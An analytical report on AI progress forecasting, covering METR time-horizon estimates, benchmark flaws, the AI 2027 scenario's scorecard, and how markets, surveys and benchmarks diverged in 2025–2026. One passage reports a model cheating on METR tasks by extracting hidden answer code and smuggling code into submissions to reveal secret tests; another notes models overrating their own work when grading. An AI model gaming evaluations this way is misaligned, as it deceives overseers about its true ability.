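METR first published Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on 20 February 2026 as 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March it corrected the figure to 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so the mistake had inflated their horizons by up to a quarter.

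METR computes the interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from its collection, allowing repeats, then does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to this new set and repeats the process many times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

The upper end is so high because the collection has few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people an estimated eight hours or more, none takes more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on five of the 31. When a random draw leaves out the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the remaining tasks give little evidence of the limit of its ability. The range from 5.3 to 66 hours spans about 3.6 doublings, or roughly 16 months of progress at a doubling every 131 days.

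The bootstrap allows for luck in the choice of tasks but not for errors in the human times or in the shape of the curve. METR's March analysis tested several alternatives:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First published | 14.5 hours |
| Corrected | 12.0 hours |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
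| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5.3 hours |

The third row looks backwards because crediting the model with more successes lowers its horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people a minute or two, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. More successes on easy tasks make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

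The human times are uncertain too. METR reckons that about 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are more likely than others to be too long, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Ignoring people who tried a task and failed has the opposite effect, because it makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

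Even the lowest figure in the table, a rise from 50 minutes to 5.3 hours in a year, means a doubling about every four and a half months. Adjusting the 2025 starting point would not change this much, because METR found that errors in the human times made little difference to the estimates for models released before Opus 4.5. The seven-month line in the backtest was too slow under all of these analyses.

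A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so a model could go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

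Horizon growth did not slow once models were past that flat stretch, as it should have if the stretch explained the rapid growth. Horizons doubled about every four months between GPT-4's November 2023 version, at 3.6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, and a little faster over the following year, up to Opus 4.6.

### Where to start the line

METR's January data give three doubling times, depending on the earliest model included in the fit. The last column uses each one to estimate when a model would reach a working month (about 167 hours), starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

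| Models in the fit | Doubling time | A working month at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |
| Released since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Released since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |

A forecaster can defend any of these rows. The full record has the most data, but it begins with GPT-2, which could manage tasks of about two seconds and was built very differently from today's systems. The recent record is more relevant but depends on fewer models, so one unusually strong release can change the slope. Some of the recent speed may also come from companies using a rising share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers), and that share can't rise forever.

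The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, it was 165 days with the older task set and 131 days with the newer one.

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than in the past, but not much faster. He had thought it possible that horizons would reach eight hours by that August. GPT-5 fell far short of that, but Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later.

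### When the tasks run out

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026, reached the limit of what METR could measure. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so METR attached its 16-hour warning to the chart in May and stopped giving precise estimates in that range.

Cheating caused a separate problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a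 failure can understate its ability, but counting it as a success rewards something the task forbids.

Kinniment and colleagues extended the scale in November with longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, doubling every four months would give 32 hours by November 2026, and doubling every seven months would give 6.7 hours. The four-month projection is within about a quarter of the reported result, although the new tasks differ from those that produced the starting point.

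The growth holds mainly for work that a program can check. The November update also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. In its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) similarly judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

A trend line also assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate, which may not hold if AI speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's study of Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's research work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders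 can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

That estimate relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Time horizons show no comparable acceleration, since their doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the four months seen in early 2025. Anthropic's progress may have sped up more than the field's, or the two indicators may measure different skills.

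Even with enough tasks to measure it, a very long time horizon might not be very informative. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split one bug fix, but almost any year-long project consists of smaller pieces. If most long projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team needs. For work that divides easily, that would be far shorter than the time one person needs.

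### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. It included enough numbers for the group to grade the scenario's first year. A pace of 1 means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. This figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but the group preferred the first method because seven of the 15 were about computing power.

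| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The group compares METR's data on coding time horizons with two forecast curves. The chart it originally shared with the scenario contained an error, and horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that chart. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve in which AI takes over coding in March 2027, one of many that the group's April 2025 forecasting model produced. The scenario's most important trend could therefore be called about 50% too fast or almost exactly right, depending on which curve counts as the forecast.

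If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, so it moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The scenario's figures for 2026 also look mixed so far. It projected that the leading company would earn $55 billion a year, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion works out to about $67 billion a year. It also projected that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is similar, though it measures a different quantity, and Mowshowitz considers it several months ahead of the scenario. But the group's central curve put the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks by the end of the year, while METR's November update put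 even the 50% horizon, which is longer than the 80% one, at roughly one working week.

### What a passing score leaves out

On SWE-bench Verified, a model passes when its fix satisfies the project's automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems inflate scores and faulty tests lower them, so a score alone doesn't show how well a model would repair new software.

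Automatic tests also check only whether the code works. When METR asked the projects' maintainers to judge fixes that had passed, they rejected half, mostly for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, 2026). If that share applied to the best score of 2025, 80.9%, maintainers would accept about 40% of the fixes. The trend could still be sound if the rejected share stayed constant, but it would mislead if developers trained models to pass tests without making them better at writing code that maintainers want.

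The software around a model also affects its score. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%, Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so Astra is either 21 points ahead of Fable or about nine points behind, depending on which Astra score is used. The 100% shows what Astra can do with good support, but the 70.3% is the fairer comparison with other models. A trend line that mixes scores from standard and adapted setups partly measures how much effort went into the setup.

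METR's results also depend on the software used to run the tests, though less. When METR switched to a new system, OpenAI's o3 did significantly worse on the same tasks, and its time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78. Across all models the differences were small, and METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls METR's tasks contrived and criticizes the small, biased sample of people who supplied the human times. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test. The criticism of the sample is valid for the length of the horizons, but a steady bias in the human times would change every horizon by a similar factor and leave the slope of the trend unchanged. The slope would be wrong if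 METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test without METR's data.

The WeirdML benchmark provides a partial check, because its tasks and estimates of human time come from elsewhere. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, one exponential curve fits models from June 2023 to February 2026 well. But language models estimated how long the tasks would take people, and the analysis has no measured human times to check those estimates against.

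### Tests on real work

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's capabilities index.

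In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so a company that used AI to grade AI would probably overrate the AI's work. The models did best at analyzing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. Epoch tested the models only on the kind of work it does, and its graders knew what they wanted, which may have made the standard stricter than another employer's.

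OpenAI has published data on a much larger amount of real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, compared with the working week METR measured on its own tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a much wider gap at 80% success. He converted scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons and compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google for work inside those companies. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The leading model on 1 September had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes).

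The size of that gap depends heavily on the 80% threshold. A model with the same curve as Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes if every task were possible. If 10% of the tasks that staff give it are impossible as described, its 80% horizon drops to about 22 minutes, and if 15% are impossible, to about 7. Real requests are often unclear or unworkable, while METR removes such tasks from its collection. Naam lists impossible tasks among readers' objections, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which publishes no comparable data, is far ahead.

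Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts, based on OpenAI's 80% figures from June to October. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests faster growth, doubling from 23% in March to 46% in October. If success falls as gradually with task length as it does in METR's data, that corresponds to a horizon almost six times as long after seven months. OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different tasks in October than in March, so neither comparison settles how fast real-world ability is growing. All these measures do, however, put real-world horizons well below METR's.

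### Gains that fixed tests hide

Fixed benchmarks can also make progress look slower than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 scored no higher than Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but METR's time horizon estimate rose from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6. During 2025, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose by only nine points, while combined revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold. Customers evidently paid for abilities that the benchmark did not measure, or for small gains in reliability that made the models useful in more jobs.

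METR's time horizon estimates can be too low as well as too high. Cotra lists projects that would take people weeks or months but that AI agents had completed by early 2026, such as writing a C compiler and moving a large video game to a new system. The results were not perfect, but she thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on software tasks specified this precisely, when METR's estimate was about 12 hours.

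An overall index can also hide uneven progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra has the top overall score on Epoch's index, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The software engineering score is the relevant one for forecasting AI's effect on programming jobs, and the mathematics score may be the relevant one for forecasting scientific discovery.

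Mathematics has produced the largest gap between scores and results. FrontierMath's best score rose from 24% at the start of 2025 to 40.7% at the end, and an S-curve through those two points gives about 60% for the end of 2026. That forecast gave no indication of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November, which Romero reports has passed several independent checks. An ordinary benchmark needs an answer key, so it has to leave out unsolved problems, including those whose solution would matter most. Epoch AI now runs a separate benchmark of open problems, but a model scores zero on it until it makes a discovery, so extrapolating its earlier scores can't predict when that will happen.

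## When did the signals disagree, and what happened next?

Benchmark trends, surveys and prices have pointed in different directions at least five times since the start of 2025. Two signals contradict each other only when they forecast the same thing for the same period, which they often don't. A software company's share price depends on its future profits, while a benchmark score depends on what a model can do, so both can be right when one falls and the other rises.

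### January 2025: DeepSeek and Nvidia

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia's shares closed 16.86% lower. The company lost $589 billion in value, the most any company had ever lost in a day (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025).

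Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) treated R1 as a threat to American dominance in AI. The worry about Nvidia was that companies would buy fewer chips if a good model needed far fewer of them. If investors wanted a 10% annual return and expected Nvidia to trade at 20 times earnings in 2035, its $589 billion loss in market value implies that they had cut their forecast of its annual profit by then by about $76 billion.

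Nvidia answered by praising R1 as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", which means getting better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each request. On that view, better reasoning models would need more chips to run, even if they needed fewer to train. Cheaper AI also attracts more use. If the cost of an answer falls to a tenth, chip spending stays the same if people ask for ten times as many answers and grows if they ask for more.

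The five largest investors in AI data centers increased their spending from about $200 billion in 2024, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates*, to $381 billion in 2025, by the Wachters' count. Nvidia's revenue rose 65% in the fiscal year that began on the day of the crash.

Benchmarks did not conflict with the share price, because R1 was good news about capability and the price fell on fears about chip sales. The real contradiction was between Nvidia's investors and Nvidia's customers, who kept raising their budgets. The customers' plans were the better guide to the next two years. (The AI Digest's respondents, who made their forecasts around the turn of the year, also expected AI companies' revenue to more than triple in 2025, and even that was too low.)

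The fall could still have been reasonable. If investors saw a one-in-six chance that DeepSeek's methods would wipe out most of Nvidia's future profits, a fall of about a sixth was justified, and the boom that followed was the likelier outcome. The timing is harder to defend. DeepSeek had published its cost figure in a public technical paper in late December, a month before the crash, and Nvidia's share price barely moved in response for four weeks.

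Investors who were right about demand did not earn especially high returns either. Nvidia closed at $152.55 on 30 November 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*), only about 7% above its price just before the DeepSeek fall.

### August 2025: GPT-5 and the failed pilots

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation about what it would do. Many users found it a modest improvement, and complaints led OpenAI to bring back an older model within days. Later that month the press covered a report in which MIT's Project NANDA concluded that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. On 19 August the Nasdaq fell about 1.5%, Nvidia about 3.5% and the software company Palantir about 9%. The report was not the only reason to sell, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just told reporters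 that investors were overexcited about AI.

The report found that 60% of organizations had evaluated an AI tool built for their own processes, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. Most headlines presented the other 95% as the failure rate for pilots, but that figure includes organizations that never ran one. Of the organizations that did, one in four succeeded. Far more organizations, nearly 40%, reported deploying a general-purpose chatbot. The evidence was thin, consisting of 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public projects.

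METR's time-horizon trend held for GPT-5 and the models that followed it. Anyone who took the pessimism of August 2025 as evidence that AI had stalled was proved wrong within months. Several people who publish AGI forecasts moved their dates later during 2025, but most of those who revised them in early 2026 moved them earlier again.

The report measured company profits, while the trend measured the length of the coding tasks that models could complete. That length can double while most firms still don't know how to use the models for work such as invoicing. The same report found that workers at over 90% of the companies surveyed used personal AI tools for their jobs, though only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription, so some of the benefit would not have appeared in company accounts. Customers were paying for AI, and Anthropic's annualized revenue more than doubled between July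 2025 and January 2026.

The Nasdaq was back at a record by the second week of September. Its dip had been much smaller than the commentary suggested, and a one-day fall of 1.5% was weak evidence of how investors viewed AI.

### February 2026: the fall in software shares

Six months later, according to Robeco's *Divergent* (2026), investors had gone from fearing that AI was overhyped to fearing that it could automate large parts of the economy. The trigger was a set of plugins that Anthropic released on 30 January for Claude Cowork, its tool for office work. The plugins covered tasks such as sales, legal review and financial analysis.

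| Date | News | Market move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Investors react to the plugins | S&P software and services index down 4%, or more than $285 billion; LegalZoom down nearly 20% |
| 12 February | Wider worry about companies that AI might hurt | S&P 500 down 1.6%, Nasdaq down 2% |
| 20 February | Anthropic releases a tool that finds and patches security flaws | Shares of security software firms fall |
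| 23 February | Citrini essay, tariff changes and new Claude Code features | S&P 500 down more than 1%, Dow down 1.7%, IBM down 13% |

The figures for the first and third dates come from *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*. Those for 12 February come from Choe's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026), and those for 23 February from Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026). Software and services companies lost about $1 trillion between 28 January and 10 February, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026). A large software fund had fallen 32% from its September peak, so the slide had started well before the plugins.

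Some companies' shares fell although their business was doing well. AppLovin, an advertising software firm, lost 19.7% on 12 February after reporting a higher profit than analysts expected. Its chief executive complained of "a real disconnect between market sentiment and the reality of our business". His complaint overlooks that a share price depends mostly on profits many years away, although nothing in the company's results supported the fall.

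Near the end, Citrini Research, a small firm with a popular investment newsletter, published the essay that people remember, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", co-written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, spend the savings on more AI, and replace more workers. Laid-off people stop spending and default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 falls 38%. OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the opening, which describes the text as "a scenario, not a prediction".

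No one can tell how much the essay moved prices. On 23 February investors were also reacting to changes in U.S. tariffs, and IBM's shares fell sharply after Anthropic made an announcement about its coding tool. The S&P 500 had fallen more on 12 February without any such essay. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) treats the 23 February drop as part of a series of falls that began with the plugins.

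Meanwhile, in early February, the University of Chicago's Clark Center (2026) asked a panel of academics how the AI boom would affect the neutral, or natural, real interest rate over the next two years. Of the 44 who answered, nearly 60% expected a negligible effect, which American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* gives as less than 0.2 percentage points. GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports that 58% expected inflation to change by 0.2 points or less, 24% expected a modest rise and 13% expected a larger fall.

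The poll and the share prices are compatible, though they look like opposite views of AI. A legal software firm can lose all its customers to Claude by 2032 without any effect on the neutral rate by February 2028. Even over the same period, a shift in profits from software firms to AI developers, or to customers who now pay less, changes who gets the money much more than how much the economy produces. In his interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin similarly took the episode as a sign of how much share prices depend on the distant future, because the average payment behind them is 10 or 20 years away.

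Dubach argues in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* that investors contradicted themselves by marking down the hyperscalers because their AI spending might earn too little, while marking down software firms because AI might replace them. "Both cannot be true," he writes. But both can be true if competition pushes the price of AI so low that customers drop their old software and the AI companies still earn a poor return, much as railway investors did in the 1840s.

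The essay and its critics were forecasting the same thing, so their disagreement was real. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days, and *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes its case. The firm said that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was not rising quickly. It also argued that mass automation would need far more computing power, which would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper than machines for some tasks.

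Citadel also made an accounting argument that whatever an economy produces is somebody's income, so if wages fall, profits rise, and the owners of those profits spend, invest or pay tax on them. Halperin was unconvinced by the essay for the same reason. According to Halperin's interviewer, David Beckworth, the economist Alex Imas could produce the collapse in formal models only with extreme assumptions, for example about how little the owners of capital spend.

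Job postings are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies that stop buying software and build their own with AI need engineers, so postings could rise while software firms fail. A milder version of the essay's argument is also consistent with the accounting. In the "Engels' pause" of early industrial Britain, output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated, without a collapse in demand.

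By July investors were moving money the other way, out of chip shares and into software, as Constantin (2026) describes in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*. The chip index fell 12% in two trading days while the Dow hit a record. U.S. unemployment was 4% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, but an ING economist quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) attributed this more to people leaving the workforce than to new jobs.

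The outcome is still unknown. The memo was dated June 2028, so its forecast has a year and a half to run, and software firms could keep growing through 2027 and still lose their business later. The poll will be easier to check in February 2028, but only roughly, because nobody can observe the neutral rate.

### October to December 2026: a falling market and a famous proof

The largest fall came in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq set a record on 6 October. On 5 November it fell 5.5%, to about 12% below that record, and on 4 December it closed slightly lower, at 24,187. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, lost 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November. According to Ehsan, it had last fallen by more than 10% in two consecutive months in 2008.

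On 20 November the index fell 10.73%, although AI capabilities had rarely seemed to be advancing faster. That day Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. By August AI had also settled more than a dozen lesser open questions in mathematics, and in its November update METR estimated time horizons at about a working week.

Reporters attributed the falls to politics, financing and construction. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November, and voters in many places backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict data centers. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports a UBS estimate that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the U.S. data-center capacity due in 2028. Smaller companies that rent out computing power were already struggling to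 borrow because interest rates had risen since late summer. For one of them, CoreWeave, the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record.

Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology, moved his forecast for the peak in spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes his estimate that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the U.S. would never be built. He still expected the large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. A fund manager told Reuters that the market's focus was shifting from AI's promise to its price.

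So far, share prices and benchmark trends have reflected different things. A proof in number theory brings in no revenue, and a rule against building data centers in Texas does not make Claude worse at mathematics. But fewer data centers would eventually mean less computing power for training, and the two signals would then reflect related things.

The effect of a backlash against data centers may be small. Suppose data-center capacity would have grown by 50% in 2028, but 30% of the planned additions don't happen. Capacity then grows by 35% and ends the year 10% lower than planned, a delay of about three months at the planned growth rate. A backlash that lasted several years would matter much more. A trend line fitted to past scores can't account for one, because companies faced nothing like it while they built the data centers behind those scores.

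The signals came closer to a real contradiction on 4 December. According to media reports, OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months before and almost 20% below its own target. Customers had responded coolly to its latest model, GPT-6.2, although that model had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in its adapted setup. The chip index fell 6.4% that day, one session after closing above 10,000. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the index 36% below its June record. Nvidia lost 7.8%, partly because it was going to miss the filing deadline for its quarterly report.

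OpenAI's benchmark scores were a misleading guide to its sales that autumn. But OpenAI may have been losing customers to a competitor, in which case its flat revenue is weak evidence about demand for AI. Anthropic's revenue had risen 45% in the third quarter, and Epoch's graders preferred its Claude Fable 5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra on real work. Even $50 billion is about two and a half times what OpenAI was earning at the end of 2025.

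Bond yields did not help show whether investors thought AI was selling too little or becoming too good. The 10-year Treasury yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02% on 4 December, when shares fell because AI was selling less than expected. It had also fallen on 12 February, from 4.18% to 4.10%, when shares fell because investors feared AI might be too good. Investors bought government bonds for safety on both days, and weak economic reports added to the demand.

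The size of the disagreement also depends on the starting date. The chip index more than doubled between the end of 2025 and its peak on 22 June 2026. On 4 December it was 36% below that peak but still up 32% for the year, so someone measuring from January would conclude that prices had agreed with the benchmarks.

On 27 November the Nasdaq rose 2.3% as investors bought AI shares that had fallen, but it was still heading for its worst November since 2008, according to The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The index could recover by spring, as Nvidia did after DeepSeek, or keep falling for two years, as the Nasdaq did after March 2000, though the underlying technology succeeded after both of those declines.

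### The standing disagreement over dates

Laboratory staff, outside experts and bond investors have disagreed for years about when AI will transform the world. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The median expert on LEAP expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. The 10-year real yield of 2.95% on 3 December implies at most about a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

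Much of the gap between the staff's and the experts' forecasts comes from the questions they answered. The staff forecast one great discovery, which is a far lower bar than AGI as LEAP defines it, so one person could consistently hold both views. If the Riemann proof counts as such a discovery, the staff's forecast came true about three months after they made it, yet nobody claims that the proof brought AGI.

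The experts don't clearly contradict the bond market either. Their median answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and AGI as they define it might not make a bond's payoff worthless.

Taken literally, the staff's answers contradict the bond market. In Anthropic's economic model, the median employee's answers imply U.S. growth of 17.1% in 2030. With Chow and colleagues' settings, the interest-rate formula converts ordinary growth of 2% into a real rate of 3%, almost exactly the current 10-year yield. If growth instead climbed steadily to 17.1% by 2030 and stayed there, the average rate over the ten years to 2036 would be about 16%. Even a single year of 17.1% growth, with 2% in every other year, would add 1.5 percentage points to the 10-year yield.

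The disagreement has several possible explanations. The 17.1% comes from a model, and an employee who expects AI to do most of her work might reject that figure for the whole economy. Bond investors may not have thought about the question, or yields may respond to AI as they do in Maresca's later model, where the safe rate falls during a boom. Otherwise, one of the signals is badly wrong.

Halperin told the Mercatus Center that people in San Francisco are betting tens of billions of dollars, and their careers, that another Industrial Revolution is close. Beckworth suggested that eventually either those investors must go bankrupt or AI must take off. Halperin thought neither had to happen, because AI could bring a surge like the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, with AI companies' revenue growing very fast, while the economy stays far below 30% annual growth for five, ten or even twenty years.

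That middle path would leave all three groups partly right and would be hard to recognize as it happened. The disagreement will not be settled for years. The first firm test is U.S. growth in 2030. If it is 3%, the staff's implied figure will have been wrong, whatever AI can do by then. If it is anywhere near 17%, long-term bonds will have been one of the worst investments of the decade.

### The five episodes side by side

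| Episode | Prices | Practitioners and experts | Benchmarks | Real contradiction? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Nvidia fell 17% in a day; too gloomy about chip demand in 2025 | AI Digest respondents expected revenue to more than triple; right direction, still too low | Right that cheap models were improving; no evidence on chip sales | Yes, between Nvidia's investors and its customers | Known for 2025 |
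| GPT-5 and the pilots, August 2025 | Nasdaq fell 1.5% in a day; recovered within three weeks | Report plausible on company profits; those who saw a stall in AI were wrong | Right: time horizons grew at least as fast as before | Only for those who inferred a stall | Known for capability, unclear for profits |
| Software shares, February 2026 | Software and services lost about $1 trillion; partly reversed by July | Most economists expected a negligible effect on the neutral rate within two years | Right that AI could do longer software tasks; no evidence on software firms' profits | No, except over the Citrini scenario | Unknown |
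| Autumn 2026 | Chip index fell 25% in two months; OpenAI's flat revenue supports some of the worry | Ives cut his forecast for spending growth; too early to score | Right about longer tasks; gave no warning of the Riemann proof or OpenAI's flat sales | Partly, over OpenAI's revenue | Unknown |
| Arrival dates | Long-term yields fit little or no AI boom within ten years | Staff expect far more by 2030 than outside experts do by 2040 | Fast growth on checkable tasks; no date for AGI | Yes, between staff and bonds | Unknown until at least 2030 |

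The table can't show which signal is best. Only two of the five episodes have a roughly settled outcome, and a signal no better than a coin flip would get both right one time in four. The choice of cases also biases the table against prices. Four of the five were included because shares fell sharply enough to make the news, and such a list will contain more overreactions than a random one. The table leaves out every month in which prices rose steadily along with the benchmarks, and all of 2023, when Nvidia's shares more than tripled. A list that started from benchmark surprises, or from surveys that turned out badly wrong, would make a different signal look bad.

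## Which forecasts best in other fields: prices, surveys or trends?

Too few forecasts about AI have resolved to show which signal is most reliable. Researchers in other fields have compared prices, surveys and trends on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. No method was best everywhere, and a result applies to AI only if the conditions that produced it also hold for AI.

### Inflation

Inflation is a good test case because the government publishes it every month and all three kinds of evidence bear on it. Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2006), in *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?*, compared four ways of forecasting U.S. inflation a year ahead:

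- time-series models, which extend inflation's own past
- regressions that add measures of economic activity, such as GDP growth
- models that infer expected inflation from Treasury yields
- three surveys, two of economists and one of households

They repeated the forecasts over 1985 to 2002 and measured the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss. The table shows this error in percentage points for consumer prices. For models based on activity or yields, it shows only the best of each kind, chosen with hindsight, which makes them look more accurate than they would have been in practice.

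| Method | 1985–2002 | 1995–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Livingston survey of economists | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Michigan survey of households | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Best model using economic activity | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Simple time-series model | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| "No change" from the past year | 1.18 | 1.13 |
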